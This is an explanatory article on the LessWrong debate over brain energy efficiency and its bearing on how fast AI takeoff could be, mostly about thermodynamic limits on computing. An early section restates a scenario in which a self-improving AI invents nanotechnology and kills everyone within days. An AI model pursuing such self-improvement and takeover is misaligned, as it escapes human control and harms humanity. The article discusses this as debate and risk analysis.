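# The LessWrong dispute over brain efficiency and AI doom

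## What did Jacob Cannell claim, and whom was he answering?

The LessWrong dispute over brain efficiency, mostly from 2022 and 2023, is about how close the human brain comes to the physical limits of computing and what that means for the danger from artificial intelligence. LessWrong is an online forum about reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2009 and also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. For well over a decade he has warned that an AI slightly smarter than people could improve itself until, within days or weeks, it was far beyond them, and that it would then probably kill everyone. Forum members call that sudden rise "foom"; the more neutral term is fast takeoff. Jacob Cannell, an engineer, answered that the brain is already near the practical limits, which would leave a machine of human ability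 little room for a sudden leap.

In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Cannell lists his background as neuroscience, deep learning (the training of large artificial neural networks) and programming for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of that training. He adds in the comments that he runs one of the larger markets for rented GPU time, so he could see how much computing power anyone could obtain at short notice. He called Yudkowsky's model "brazenly naively overconfident".

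Cannell still thought AI was dangerous. When a reader objected that even a small chance of catastrophe would justify caution, he was sympathetic and put his own probability of doom at "perhaps 5% to 10%", compared with a figure above 50 percent for Yudkowsky. He agreed that AI was the dominant risk and thought it obvious that AIs would end up much smarter than humans, mainly because they would run faster on much more power. If they did drive humanity extinct, he expected it to happen slowly, as machines out-competed people economically. Two readers told him he should have said so at the top of the post.

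### The sequence of posts

Cannell objected to a passage in Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue from late 2021 about predicting the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky was rejecting the method of a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who had put the chance of "transformative AI" by 2052 at 50 percent. Yudkowsky thought a skilled enough builder could make a mind with less computing power than a brain uses, partly because he estimated that the brain computes half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows at its temperature.

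In January 2022 Cannell published *Brain Efficiency*, a long post with some seventy footnotes, which he later described as a refutation of that estimate. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a forum member who admired the post, thought it drew less discussion than it deserved. The argument escalated within a single week of April 2023. On the 24th Cannell posted *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, and about eight hours later a pseudonymous user, DaemonicSigil, argued in a reply post that the brain is nowhere near the thermodynamic limits. On the 26th Gietelink Oldenziel offered money for serious checks of the physics in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, and Yudkowsky disputed Cannell's numbers in the comments. On the 27th Cannell posted a partly rewritten version of his case, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*.

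Several other people matter to what follows. Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong and posts as habryka, argued mostly about relevance. John Wentworth works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. The researcher Ege Erdil, the pseudonymous user spxtr and Steven Byrnes, a physicist who had moved into AI safety, argued mostly about physics. From his first reading, Byrnes had thought Cannell wrong about interconnect, the wiring that carries signals between computing elements. He mostly kept out of the argument because he did not think the point directly mattered for AI risk, until the prize drew him into a fifteen-comment exchange. He set out his objections on 21 June 2023 in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). On 24 July, Gietelink Oldenziel's *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award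 Ceremony* (2023) named Erdil, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Byrnes as the winners.

### Yudkowsky's case, as Cannell restated it

Cannell reduces the case for doom to four assumptions in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*:

1. The brain is inefficient hardware, in its use of energy and by other measures that bear on intelligence per dollar.
2. The mind is inefficient software, a tangle of special-purpose tricks that evolution piled up.
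3. There is enormous room for improvement in both software and hardware. For hardware the main hope is Drexlerian nanotechnology: machines that would build things atom by atom from stiff materials such as diamond, as the engineer Eric Drexler proposed.
4. The space of possible minds is vast and human minds occupy a tiny corner of it, so an AI will almost certainly come out alien to human values.

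In Cannell's telling, these lead to the following story. A team builds an AI a little smarter than a person. It rewrites its own code to make a smarter AI, which does the same. When the AI can't improve its software any further, it invents nanotechnology and keeps growing with better hardware. Eventually it has more intelligence than all of humanity, and it kills everyone, perhaps within days or hours. Cannell accepts the first step and rejects the rest. He argues that if the brain and mind are both efficient, the AI has little to improve. He also argues that if AI minds are not alien, doom is not the default outcome, whether or not his efficiency claims hold.

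His case against the fourth assumption rests on how language models are trained and is independent of the dispute over energy and wires. Engineers can copy one neural network into another by training the second on the inputs and outputs of the first, a technique called distillation. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so Cannell regards their training as a partial distillation of human minds, and he points to their human-like weaknesses, such as trouble with multiplying large numbers. One commenter objected that a model can reproduce a human error without sharing the thinking behind it. Another argued that expressing human values is a capability that doesn't constrain a model's behavior, as users show when they talk a chatbot out of its rules. Cannell conceded that his argument does not by itself show that AI will be safe, and claimed only that it removes a reason to expect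 AI to be unsafe.

In the first comment, Habryka disputed the list itself, writing that none of the first three items struck him as an assumption of Yudkowsky's view. The third seemed to him to repeat the first, and he said the second misdescribed at least his own beliefs. He wrote that more efficient hardware was "just one of a long list of ways" to get AIs much smarter than humans, and named huge datacentres and faster clock speeds among the others. Cannell replied that he was arguing against one specific story, in which an AI rapidly improves itself and develops nanotechnology, and that to refute it he needed to disprove only its weakest steps.

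*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* partly supports Cannell's account of Yudkowsky's position. Yudkowsky did assert there, with great confidence, that the brain's hardware and software both fall far short of what is possible, much as Cannell reports. But he was making an argument about forecasting. If a mind can run on much less computing power than a brain, then the brain's computing power is a poor guide to when AGI will arrive. Cannell drew on his knowledge of Yudkowsky's wider views to add the step from an inefficient brain to a takeover within days.

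### The physical terms

Orders of magnitude, which the forum shortens to OOM, come up throughout the dispute. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so six make a million, and Yudkowsky's half a million is a little under six.

The Landauer limit, named after the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer, is the least heat a computer must release when it erases one bit of information. It equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature.

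Even basic logic operations can erase information. An AND gate takes in two bits and puts out one. If the output is 0, the input could have been any of three pairs of bits, so information has been lost and heat must be released. Today's chips compute in this irreversible way, and Cannell holds that brains do too. A reversible computer would keep enough information at every step to run the calculation backwards, so it could in principle use less energy per operation than the Landauer limit. Nobody has built a practical one at scale. Cannell classes reversible computers with quantum computers as "exotic" and limits his claims to irreversible ones.

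A design is Pareto-efficient when no one can improve it on one measure without making it worse on another. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* gives the example of cars, where extra mass improves crash safety but reduces fuel economy. The set of all such designs is the Pareto frontier. A young technology starts far from the frontier, so engineers can improve it in every respect at once, but as it matures they mostly have to sacrifice one quality to improve another.

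Cannell needs the idea because a system can be near the frontier without being near a thermodynamic limit. He notes that a car is far from the speed of light, yet nobody calls it an inefficient vehicle for that reason. He thinks Yudkowsky most likely meant by his figure that someone could build an equally capable brain that used a millionth of the energy without being much larger or slower, and he calls that mistaken. If Yudkowsky meant only that a hypothetical reversible computer could be more efficient than the brain, then in Cannell's opinion they agree, and the figure doesn't support the case for doom.

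### The argument of January 2022

*Brain Efficiency* opens by linking the speed of AI takeoff to how close the brain is to the practical limits on energy efficiency. If the brain falls about six orders of magnitude short of those limits, hardware can still improve by about a factor of a million after engineers first build a machine that matches the brain. Cannell equates that improvement with perhaps two decades of Moore's Law, the long trend towards more transistors on each chip, which an AI that designed its own successors might compress into a much shorter time. If the brain is already close to the limits, matching it will use up most of the improvement that physics allows, so AGI will arrive only near the end of Moore's Law and takeoff will be slow.

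Cannell's figure of two decades to close a millionfold gap implies a doubling every year, since a million is about twenty doublings. Moore's Law is usually stated as a doubling every two years, and at that rate the gap would take four decades to close. The argument holds at either rate, because it depends on how much room for improvement remains and whether something could close the gap suddenly.

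Cannell also argued that if brains are what efficient intelligence looks like under physical constraints, AGI will come to resemble them. He expected it to need brain-like amounts of computing and data, and something like an education. He advised anyone who wanted to build benevolent AGI to drop everything and study how brains work.

The body of the post goes through efficiency measure by measure.

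| Measure | What it counts | Cannell's verdict on the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Operations per joule | Within about one order of magnitude of the limit for a machine of its size |
| Space | Operations per square or cubic millimetre | One to two orders of magnitude larger than the physical minimum, partly because it must stay cool |
| Speed | Time taken over a learned task | A million times slower than digital chips, but probably a good use of a small energy budget |
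| Circuits | Size and number of steps for basic tasks such as early vision | Probably highly efficient, though hard to establish |
| Data | Examples needed to learn something | No evidence of inefficiency, by comparison with the AI of 2021 |
| Software | How well learned algorithms suit important tasks | Outside the scope of the post |

Some of these verdicts are firmer than others. The verdict on energy rests on a physical calculation that others have checked. Those on circuits and data rest largely on comparisons between brains and the neural networks of the time. These comparisons are evidence against gross waste in the brain, but they can't rule out a better method that neither brains nor those networks use. Cannell also limits the verdict on circuits to tasks the brain evolved to do, such as seeing, and calls the case for inefficiency at multiplying large numbers "quite strong". He sets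 aside software efficiency, though a fast takeoff would depend on it first, because an AI can change its code much sooner than its chips.

He concludes that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine can be, given three constraints. It has an energy budget of 10 watts. Its surface can shed only about a kilowatt of heat per square metre, which he associates with a radius of about 10 centimetres. It learns from a lifetime of roughly 10 billion moments of experience. (Other contributors to the dispute used 20 watts, the more usual figure for the whole brain, but a factor of two makes no difference to an argument about factors of a million.) In a footnote, Cannell explains that "practical" here implies irreversible, and that an exotic computer might be much more energy-efficient, but only long after AGI had arrived on ordinary ones.

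Cannell still expected better software and neuromorphic hardware, which, like the brain, stores and processes information in the same place, to eventually cut the power a human-level AI needs to about 10 watts. He estimated that the world's near-future power supply could then support up to a trillion such AIs.

### Cannell's six-point summary

When Gietelink Oldenziel opened the prize contest, Cannell condensed his position for would-be checkers. The list in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* runs, in plainer words, like this:

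1. Every computer consists of components that are themselves simpler computers, down to elements of molecular size, a few nanometres across. (A nanometre is a billionth of a metre.) Shrinking them further is impossible in practice.
2. At that scale the Landauer limit corresponds to the strength of thermal noise. An element that has to be both fast and reliable must therefore spend well above the limit.
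3. Some elements compute and others only carry signals. A stretch of wire is a chain of elements, each of which passes its input along unchanged. Wires that avoid the energy cost exist, such as optical ones, but they are too bulky or too slow for brains and chips to use.
4. Fully reversible computers are possible in theory but pay for it heavily in size and speed. They must avoid erasing any intermediate result, they lack the automatic error correction that erasure provides, and noise disturbs them easily.
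5. The brain is near the Pareto frontier for practical 10-watt computers, with reasonable compromises between size, speed, heat and energy.
6. Computers are approaching the same frontier, though in a different region of it, and miniaturisation is nearly over.

The third point relies on the tile model of wires, in which each nanometre-sized element, or tile, uses the energy needed for a bit. Much of the physical dispute was about whether real wires behave that way.

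Cannell at first posted only the first four points on the list and called them central. One commenter accepted nearly everything in them but found them "not-at-all sufficient" to support Cannell's conclusions about takeoff. In a further reply, a commenter pointed out that the four central claims did not contain the word "brain", and complained of constant jumping between stronger and weaker claims. Cannell granted the point, relabelled the four as background and added the last two.

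Cannell wrote that nobody could prove or disprove a fast takeoff beyond doubt, and that a reader already convinced it was inevitable would probably stay convinced. But he argued that a nearly Pareto-efficient brain undercuts Yudkowsky's picture of evolution as a clumsy engineer, and with it the confidence of Yudkowsky's analysis. He thought it also makes nanotechnology an unlikely source of large gains, and makes huge gains from software less likely, because evolution was tuning the brain's learning algorithms over the same period as its hardware. The inference about software is by far the weakest of the three, because a nearly optimal synapse could still be running a mediocre algorithm.

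### Three routes to a fast takeoff

What Cannell had to block becomes clearer from a formula in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. He treats the intelligence of a system as limited by the smaller of two products:

- intelligence per operation × operations per joule × joules available
- intelligence per operation × operations per dollar × dollars available

An AI can grow by many orders of magnitude in days only if it greatly raises some of these factors, and Cannell counts three ways to improve the efficiency terms. Better software would get more intelligence from each operation on the AI's current chips. Better chips from existing factories would perform more operations per joule or per dollar. Nanotechnology would do the same through an entirely new kind of manufacturing.

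Overall, Cannell considers a fast takeoff "possible but unlikely", and he doubts that better hardware, nanotechnology or software would produce one. He argues that new GPUs take months or years to bring out and that their makers are running out of room to shrink the parts. Living cells, he says, are already nanomachines near the Pareto frontier, so the most workable nanotechnology would be something like a warehouse of brains in vats, which would take years to train. He also argues that over hundreds of millions of years, evolution repeatedly found similar ways to build intelligence, which human researchers then rediscovered. He takes this as a sign that there are no dramatically better ways left to find.

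The brain's energy efficiency matters much more to some of these routes than to others. In the comments on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, habryka pointed out that an AI cannot alter the thermodynamics of the chips it runs on. A takeoff that lasts days also leaves no time to manufacture new chips by ordinary means. Cannell agreed that his thermodynamic argument was relevant mostly to nanotechnology. If the argument is right, even successful nanotechnology would produce computers not vastly better than those that already exist. None of the three routes affects two other factors in the formula, joules and dollars, and habryka's main complaint was that an AI could simply use more of both. Cannell thought such expansion would be far too slow to count as a fast takeoff. He told habryka that, with nanotechnology set aside, the main crux was how much room for improvement remained in software.

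## How much energy must a computer spend to erase a bit?

Cannell's physical argument starts from the energy needed per bit, which he puts at about 1 electronvolt for reliable computing. An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it crosses a potential difference of one volt. The Landauer limit at room temperature is 0.018 electronvolts, which is 56 times less. Cannell counts his energy per bit once for every nanometre of wiring in the brain, and a smaller value for every charge carrier at a synapse. If his energy per bit is several times too high, so is his estimate of the least energy a brain could use.

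### From two states to one

The limit is a special case of a principle that Landauer put forward in 1961. In Physics World's summary, the principle is that any logically irreversible computation produces entropy. To see why, suppose a particle's position in one of two wells stores a bit, left for 0 and right for 1. Erasing the bit means putting the particle in the left well wherever it began. But the microscopic laws of physics are reversible, so two different starting states can never lead to exactly the same final state. Since the particle ends up on the left in either case, the difference between the two starting states must survive in the motion of the surrounding atoms.

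Suppose the surroundings have W possible arrangements before the erasure. The particle has two, so the whole system has 2W. After the erasure the particle has only one, so the surroundings must have at least 2W for different starting arrangements of the system to lead to different final ones. Entropy is k times the natural logarithm of the number of arrangements, so the entropy of the surroundings rises by at least k ln 2W − k ln W, which is k ln 2. To raise it by that much at temperature T, the computer must give the surroundings kT ln 2 of heat.

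Physicists first measured this heat half a century after Landauer predicted it. They used a laser to trap a tiny bead in a double well and tracked its motion as it flipped between the wells (Johnston 2012, *Wiping data will cost you energy*).

The derivation does not depend on speed, and reliability hardly changes the answer. If the reset fails with probability ε, some uncertainty stays in the bit, so less passes to the surroundings. The minimum heat is then kT × [ln 2 + ε ln ε + (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε)]. For a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁵, this differs from kT ln 2 by less than one part in ten trillion. For a failure rate of one half, the minimum is zero, because a bit that ends up random has not been reset.

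### Why Cannell charges one electronvolt

Cannell reads the limit differently. In *Brain Efficiency* he writes that kT ln 2 applies only at "the useless limit of 50% success/error probability or infinite transition time". He works from the chance that thermal noise flips a bit,

α = exp(−E/kT),

where E is the energy that holds the bit in place. Random jolts from the surroundings rarely exceed a few kT, and the chance of a larger one falls exponentially with its size. Put E = kT ln 2 into the formula and α comes out at exactly one half, hence the 50 percent.

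At room temperature kT is 0.0259 electronvolts, and the formula gives these error rates:

| Bit energy (electronvolts) | E/kT | Error rate from the formula | Cannell's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 2.7 | 0.067 | at least 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 0.021 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 38.7 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻²⁵ |

The first row corresponds to the 70 millivolts or so at which the brain works, where a single charge would go astray about once in fifteen tries. Cannell's figure there is sound, and in the second row he is out by a factor of two, which makes no difference to anything. The third row doesn't agree. The error rate of 10⁻²⁵ comes from a footnote to *Brain Efficiency*, and it is about a hundred million times lower than the formula allows. (Dividing by kT ln 2 instead of kT would give 6 × 10⁻²⁵, so the mistake may be a stray ln 2, but that is a guess.)

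Cannell uses the footnote to estimate how often a graphics chip would make an error if each of its transistors switched with a single electron at 1 volt. With ten billion transistors and a billion cycles per second, he gets about two errors a month, but the formula gives about 160 a second. Because reliability grows exponentially with energy, an error rate of 10⁻²⁵ takes 58 kT, or 1.5 electronvolts, so Cannell's energy figure is too low by only a factor of 1.5.

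He also cites support for the general figure from Landauer, two papers by the engineers Victor Zhirnov and Ralph Cavin and their colleagues, and the reversible-computing researcher Michael Frank. In a passage that Cannell later quoted, Frank wrote that any reliable, irreversible device must dissipate about 1 electronvolt, or 40 kT, per operation at room temperature, "full stop, end of story".

### The energy that holds a bit and the energy that becomes heat

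DaemonicSigil's *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) mainly objects that Cannell confused the energy that keeps a bit stable against noise with the energy that turns into heat when the computer erases it. The exponential formula concerns the first and Landauer's limit the second. The energy that keeps a bit stable need not all become heat, just as a car with regenerative brakes recovers some of the energy it used to reach motorway speed.

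DaemonicSigil traced the factor of about 50 to a section of Frank's paper in which Frank temporarily assumes that a computer throws away all of a bit's energy when it erases the bit. According to DaemonicSigil, Frank explains in the next section that a computer can recover part of that energy. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* had already made the same objection, arguing that a computer can operate close to the limit with almost no errors if the energy that represents a bit is much larger than the heat lost in deleting it.

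Another calculation in the comments was meant to show that reliable erasure need not take 50 kT per bit. It has 100 bits erased together, in an energy landscape where the all-zero string lies 50 kT + 100 kT ln 2 below every other string. At equilibrium the bits are almost certainly all zero. The 100 bits share the 50 kT margin for reliability, so each takes only about 1.2 kT to erase. Cannell replied that if you can only erase bits a hundred at a time, you don't really have a hundred bits. A worse problem is that nothing guides the bits downhill, so they would have to reach one string among 2¹⁰⁰ by chance, which would take far longer than the age of the universe. The example shows that thermodynamics does not require 50 kT per bit, but it would not work as a design.

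### DaemonicSigil's simulation

Within a month, DaemonicSigil had a better answer to the problem of time in *Time and energy costs to erase a bit* (2023). It first explains where a figure of tens of kT comes from, using the double well that Landauer analysed, in which a wall about 50 kT high separates two wells. To reset the bit to 0, the machine lifts the right-hand well until a particle in it can get over the wall. The particle gains energy nearly equal to the wall's full height and loses it as heat on the other side. If the particle was already on the left, lifting the empty well takes no energy, so the average is about 25 kT.

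But the wall only has to be high while the computer still needs the bit. Once the computer is ready to erase the bit, it no longer matters how often noise flips it, so the computer can lower the wall first.

To see what that saves, take two states of equal energy with no wall between them and a particle equally likely to be in either. Raise one of them slowly. Lifting a state takes energy only if the particle is in it, and when the state has reached height E the chance of that is 1/(1 + exp(E/kT)). The total cost is

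∫₀^∞ dE / (1 + exp(E/kT)) = kT ln 2.

More than 90 percent of this energy is spent in the first 3 kT of the lift. By the time the state has been raised to 40 kT, the particle has almost certainly left it, so the last part of the lift, which makes the erasure reliable, takes almost no energy. This is the central point against Cannell's figure of 1 electronvolt, and readers can check it without a computer.

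The integral assumes an infinitely slow lift. DaemonicSigil's simulation estimates how much more energy a faster lift takes. It tracks the probability that a particle is in each of several states while the machine raises and lowers their energies on a fixed schedule. The particle hops between neighbouring states at a rate of at most 1/τ, where τ is a time constant set by how strongly the surroundings jostle it. Hops to a lower energy happen at the full rate, and for hops to an energy higher by ΔE, the rate is multiplied by exp(−ΔE/kT). If the energies are held fixed, the probabilities settle into the thermal equilibrium distribution.

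The demanding case has four states in a row. The outer two store the bit, and the middle two start at high energy and act as the wall. Erasure then goes in two stages:

1. The machine lowers the middle states and raises the outer ones, so the particle moves inwards from whichever side it was on. Most of the energy involved comes back.
2. With the particle now free to hop between the two middle states, the machine slowly raises one of them until the particle is in the other.

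The erasure used 0.81 kT and took about 1,200 τ, with a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁵. With no wall to remove, it used 0.79 kT and took 139 τ. In the same simulation, erasing a bit in Landauer's double well with the wall left in place used about 20 kT. Just moving a particle from one state to another used 0.15 kT, so putting the erased bit back behind a wall would not add much.

Whether 1,200 τ is slow depends on the device. If τ were a picosecond, the erasure would take 1.2 nanoseconds, a little over one cycle of a 1-gigahertz chip. DaemonicSigil thought a better schedule would shorten the erasure considerably, and that the time grows only with the logarithm of the reliability, though this was an impression from trying a few cases. A computer could also send its discarded bits to a separate "radiator", where many slow units would erase them in parallel, so the processor would not have to wait.

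### Was the double well universal?

Cannell did not accept the result. In the comments on *Time and energy costs to erase a bit*, he treated the relation between energy and error in the double well as a rule for every change of a bit in any device. He wrote that if DaemonicSigil had a way to erase bits reliably with much less than 40 kT, it would be "a publish-worthy result". He suspected that the simulation averaged over many attempts, of which perhaps three-quarters succeeded. DaemonicSigil replied that 0.81 kT was the average energy used. A single erasure may use more or less than that, but it fails only once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

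Cannell raised a more interesting objection. He argued that a machine which moves a wall is moving other particles, and that these must sit in stable wells of their own, so the energy is still spent, only somewhere else. He compared the process to a computer made of dominoes. A standing domino needs about 40 kT of stability to withstand noise. One push can topple a long chain of them with very little energy, but standing them up again takes perhaps 80 kT each.

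DaemonicSigil answered by describing a wheel with electric charges glued around its rim. As the wheel turns, the charges pass the particle and raise and lower the energies of its states. The wheel turns in the same way whatever the bit was, so its motion records no information that must later be erased. DaemonicSigil added that Landauer's procedure also lifts a well. If every such movement created another bit to erase, Landauer's procedure would never finish either.

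Cannell insisted that the wheel would lose about 40 kT for each bit it ejected, but he gave no calculation, and the integral above contradicts his figure. The wheel does work only when the particle is in the state it is lifting, and the particle is seldom there once the lift becomes steep.

Landauer's paper doesn't support the larger figure. Its abstract, which Cannell quoted, gives the minimum heat as "the order of kT" and calls the two devices Landauer analysed "simple, but representative". The exponential Cannell took from the same paper gives the fraction of bits left in the wrong state for a given energy difference between the wells, but it doesn't imply that a machine must dissipate the whole difference. DaemonicSigil later pointed to more recent work in which a reliable erasure takes an energy of kT ln 2 plus a constant divided by the time allowed. Under that law, Cannell is right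 that reaching the limit exactly would take forever, but wrong that a machine can come close to it only by accepting a 50 percent error rate.

Frank joined the thread and explained his "full stop". He had been talking about conventional designs, which erase a bit by discarding the energy of its signal. He wrote that more complicated procedures can in theory get closer to kT ln 2, though they generally take longer. But he warned that most analyses of these procedures leave out the energy needed to run the control machinery, which can be substantial, and that only a detailed study of a concrete device would show whether it really uses less energy. DaemonicSigil's wheel is an idealized device, with a perfect bearing and a motor that wastes no energy.

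So thermodynamics permits reliable erasure at about kT, but nobody in the exchange could point to hardware that does it. DaemonicSigil agreed with Cannell that present technology is stuck at about 1 electronvolt. The disputed factor of 56 is 1.7 orders of magnitude, while Yudkowsky's half a million is 5.7, so conceding the whole factor would have moved Cannell less than a third of the way to Yudkowsky's figure on a logarithmic scale.

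### Computing without erasing

A machine must spend at least kT ln 2 of energy on each bit it erases. Once it reaches that limit, it can save more energy only by erasing fewer bits, which Frank told the thread he found more interesting than reducing the energy used per erasure. According to *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures*, a chapter on the theory of energy use in computing, Charles Bennett began studying how to design algorithms with more reversible steps in 1973. The usual method is to keep every intermediate result, copy out the answer, and then run the calculation backwards to clear the working memory. This takes extra time and memory, and theorists have spent decades studying how to trade one against the other.

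Cannell's main doubt was about noise. In a reply to Yudkowsky under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, he cited Cavin and Zhirnov, along with a theoretical model by the mathematician Siamak Taati, for the claim that fully reversible computers "rapidly forget everything as noise accumulates". Correcting an error is an erasure, because it sends both the right state and the wrong one to the right state. A machine that never erases therefore can't correct its errors, which accumulate until its memory is random. In Cannell's account, brains and ordinary chips remove the noise at every step and give off heat in doing so.

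That is a good argument against a machine that erases nothing, but a weaker one against a machine that erases only its errors. Suppose noise flips one bit in a million at each step. That adds about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty per operation, and removing it releases at least 0.00002 × kT ln 2 of heat. Real error correction would need a good deal of extra circuitry and release far more heat than this minimum, but the minimum is so low that noise alone doesn't rule out large energy savings.

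Cannell also raised practical objections in the comments on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. He wrote that optical computers are enormous and superconducting circuits are large. He expected an advanced reversible computer to be bigger than a brain and so sensitive to heat and cosmic rays that it might work well only far from the sun, or buried on the dark side of the moon. He said that hardly anyone besides Frank and some graduate students was working on reversible computing. He was still "reasonably optimistic in the long term", but expected large numbers of brain-like AIs to exist well before such machines did.

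He also used reversible computing to show how difficult a millionfold improvement in efficiency would be. By his estimate, the brain performs about 10¹⁵ synaptic operations a second on 10 watts. A machine a million times more efficient would have 10⁻²⁰ joules, or 0.06 electronvolts, for each operation, enough for three or four erasures at the Landauer limit. Cannell concluded that no irreversible multiplier could run on so little energy. His conclusion is reasonable even with DaemonicSigil's lower figure for the energy needed to erase a bit, because an ordinary digital multiplier discards many intermediate results.

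Frank was more hopeful than Cannell about where the research might lead, but not about its progress so far. He wrote in the thread that "lots of work still needs to be done" to prove any of these ideas truly practical.

### Which limit did Cannell mean?

DaemonicSigil also objected to Cannell's wording and thought the problem serious. Physicists trust thermodynamics more than almost any other theory, so saying that thermodynamics supports a claim is close to saying that the claim has been proved. Cannell wrote that the brain was near the thermodynamic limits on computing. When challenged, he defended a narrower claim by arguing that optical parts are bulky and superconductors impractical. DaemonicSigil wrote that those arguments may be right, but that in that case engineering sets the limit. The prize judge thought it was DaemonicSigil who had retreated, to exotic machines that Cannell had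 excluded from the start.

Cannell had excluded them in *Brain Efficiency*, but his later posts were less careful. One commenter interpreted his claim that the brain was near the thermodynamic limits to mean that it was near the limit of what is possible without progress on reversible computing, and called the shorter version "importantly misleading". Cannell replied, "I think that's fair", and said that he should at least have written "limits for conventional computation".

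The qualification matters because experts who use the phrase in its ordinary sense can reach the opposite conclusion. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, who studies the thermodynamics of computing, noted that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon, and he expected it to be very far from the theoretical limits of efficiency.

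Cannell conceded the wording but kept the argument. The commenter wanted him to show that the brain was near the limits for any kind of computer, since a superhuman AI might invent new kinds. Cannell refused, writing that it was as if Yudkowsky had warned that an upcoming nuclear test would set fire to the atmosphere. To answer that warning, he would only have to show that this bomb would not do it, not that no future technology ever could. The comparison works against a scenario in which an AI starts from today's graphics chips and takes over within days, but it is much weaker if the AI has years to develop better hardware.

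DaemonicSigil agreed that it made sense for Cannell to consider only near-term machines, since he was forecasting the near future, but asked why he assumed that Yudkowsky had done the same. Cannell replied that he had thought about this and that Yudkowsky's own words ruled out a broader reading. Yudkowsky had blamed the brain's waste on the thousands of ions that it pumps in and out of each stretch of nerve fibre. Cannell argued that the length of the wiring would hardly matter in a reversible computer, because signals could travel along it without losing their energy. He therefore read the remark as a complaint that nerve fibres are bad wires even by the standards of ordinary, irreversible machines.

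## Is there a minimum energy for sending a bit along a wire?

Whether nerve fibres are bad wires depends on how little energy a good wire could use. This matters because wiring takes up most of the volume of both brains and chips. If every nanometre of wire needs a minimum energy for each bit it carries, a brain with a given length of wiring needs a minimum power, however well it is designed. Cannell thought he had found that minimum and that both brains and chips were close to it.

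### One bit of energy per nanometre

In Cannell's tile model, each tile of a wire takes a bit from the neighbour on one side and passes it to the neighbour on the other. If the tile overwrites the bit it held before, it erases a bit every time a signal goes by, and each erasure takes the 1 electronvolt he assigns to a reliable bit. A tile could also pass its bit on without erasing anything, which in principle takes no energy, but Cannell rules this out because noise would build up from one tile to the next, the same reason he gave against reversible computers.

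For the length of a tile he uses the de Broglie wavelength, the wavelength that quantum mechanics gives to a moving electron. It is 1.23 nanometres for an electron with 1 electronvolt of energy, which he rounds to 1. In *Brain Efficiency* this gives

1 electronvolt per nanometre ≈ 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre = 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

A femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules. The rounding is loose, since an electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules and a tile is 1.23 nanometres long, which gives 130 femtojoules per millimetre. Cannell later quoted 81, which uses the right tile length but still rounds the electronvolt to 10⁻¹⁹ joules. If a wire can tolerate frequent errors and correct them afterwards, he allows 0.1 electronvolts per tile, or about 10 femtojoules per millimetre.

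The brain has roughly a billion metres of axons and dendrites, the fibres that carry signals away from nerve cells and into them. That is 10¹⁸ nanometres. Cannell assumes that each fibre carries 10 bits a second on average, so

10¹⁸ nanometres × 10 bits per second × 10⁻¹⁹ joules = 1 watt.

With lower reliability or fewer bits, the wiring might need 0.1 watts. He puts the brain's total power at 10 watts, so the wiring alone would need up to a tenth of that, and no redesign that kept the same length of wire could avoid it. He used the same energy per nanometre to estimate how much energy GPUs use to move data.

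The model's agreement with measurements impressed readers. Published figures for the wires on real chips range from tens to hundreds of femtojoules per bit per millimetre. One design Cannell cites, by Sunghyun Park and colleagues in 2013, used 40.4. For nerve fibres wrapped in myelin, the fatty insulation that speeds up signals, he cites the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, who estimated that an impulse uses 5 femtojoules to travel a millimetre, or about twice the Landauer limit for each nanometre. Cannell wrote that the model had repeatedly given him the right order of magnitude before he looked up the measured value.

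### A wire is one conductor at one voltage

Byrnes didn't recognise this as a description of a wire. In his account, which he credits to Eli Yablonovitch, an electrical engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, a transistor connects one end of the wire either to the ground or to a supply voltage. Metal conducts, so the whole wire goes to that voltage, and a transistor at the far end responds to it. The wire uses energy because it and the other metal nearby form a capacitor that nobody wanted. To change the wire's voltage, charge has to flow on or off it, and each change turns about

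½CV²

into heat, where C is the capacitance and V the voltage. Capacitance grows in proportion to length, so a longer wire does use more energy. But the energy also depends on the square of the voltage, and nothing about a wire requires the voltage to be anywhere near 1 volt.

In the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, Byrnes worked out an example. Take a coaxial cable, a central wire inside a metal tube, with a vacuum between them and the tube ten times as wide as the wire. To send a 1, raise the wire to +10 millivolts; to send a 0, lower it to −10 millivolts. The person at the other end only has to measure the voltage. The energy for a length L is

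½CV² = πε₀V²L / ln 10,

where ε₀ is the electric constant, 8.85 × 10⁻¹² farads per metre. This comes to 0.0012 femtojoules per millimetre, some 60,000 times less than Cannell's 81.

The total for a millimetre of this wire is about 7.5 electronvolts. That is more than Cannell requires for one reliable bit, so noise does not threaten the signal. Thermal noise on a capacitor this small is about 0.4 millivolts, against a signal of 10 millivolts. Byrnes and Cannell agree closely on the energy a bit needs, but disagree about whether sending it along the wire takes that energy once or a million times.

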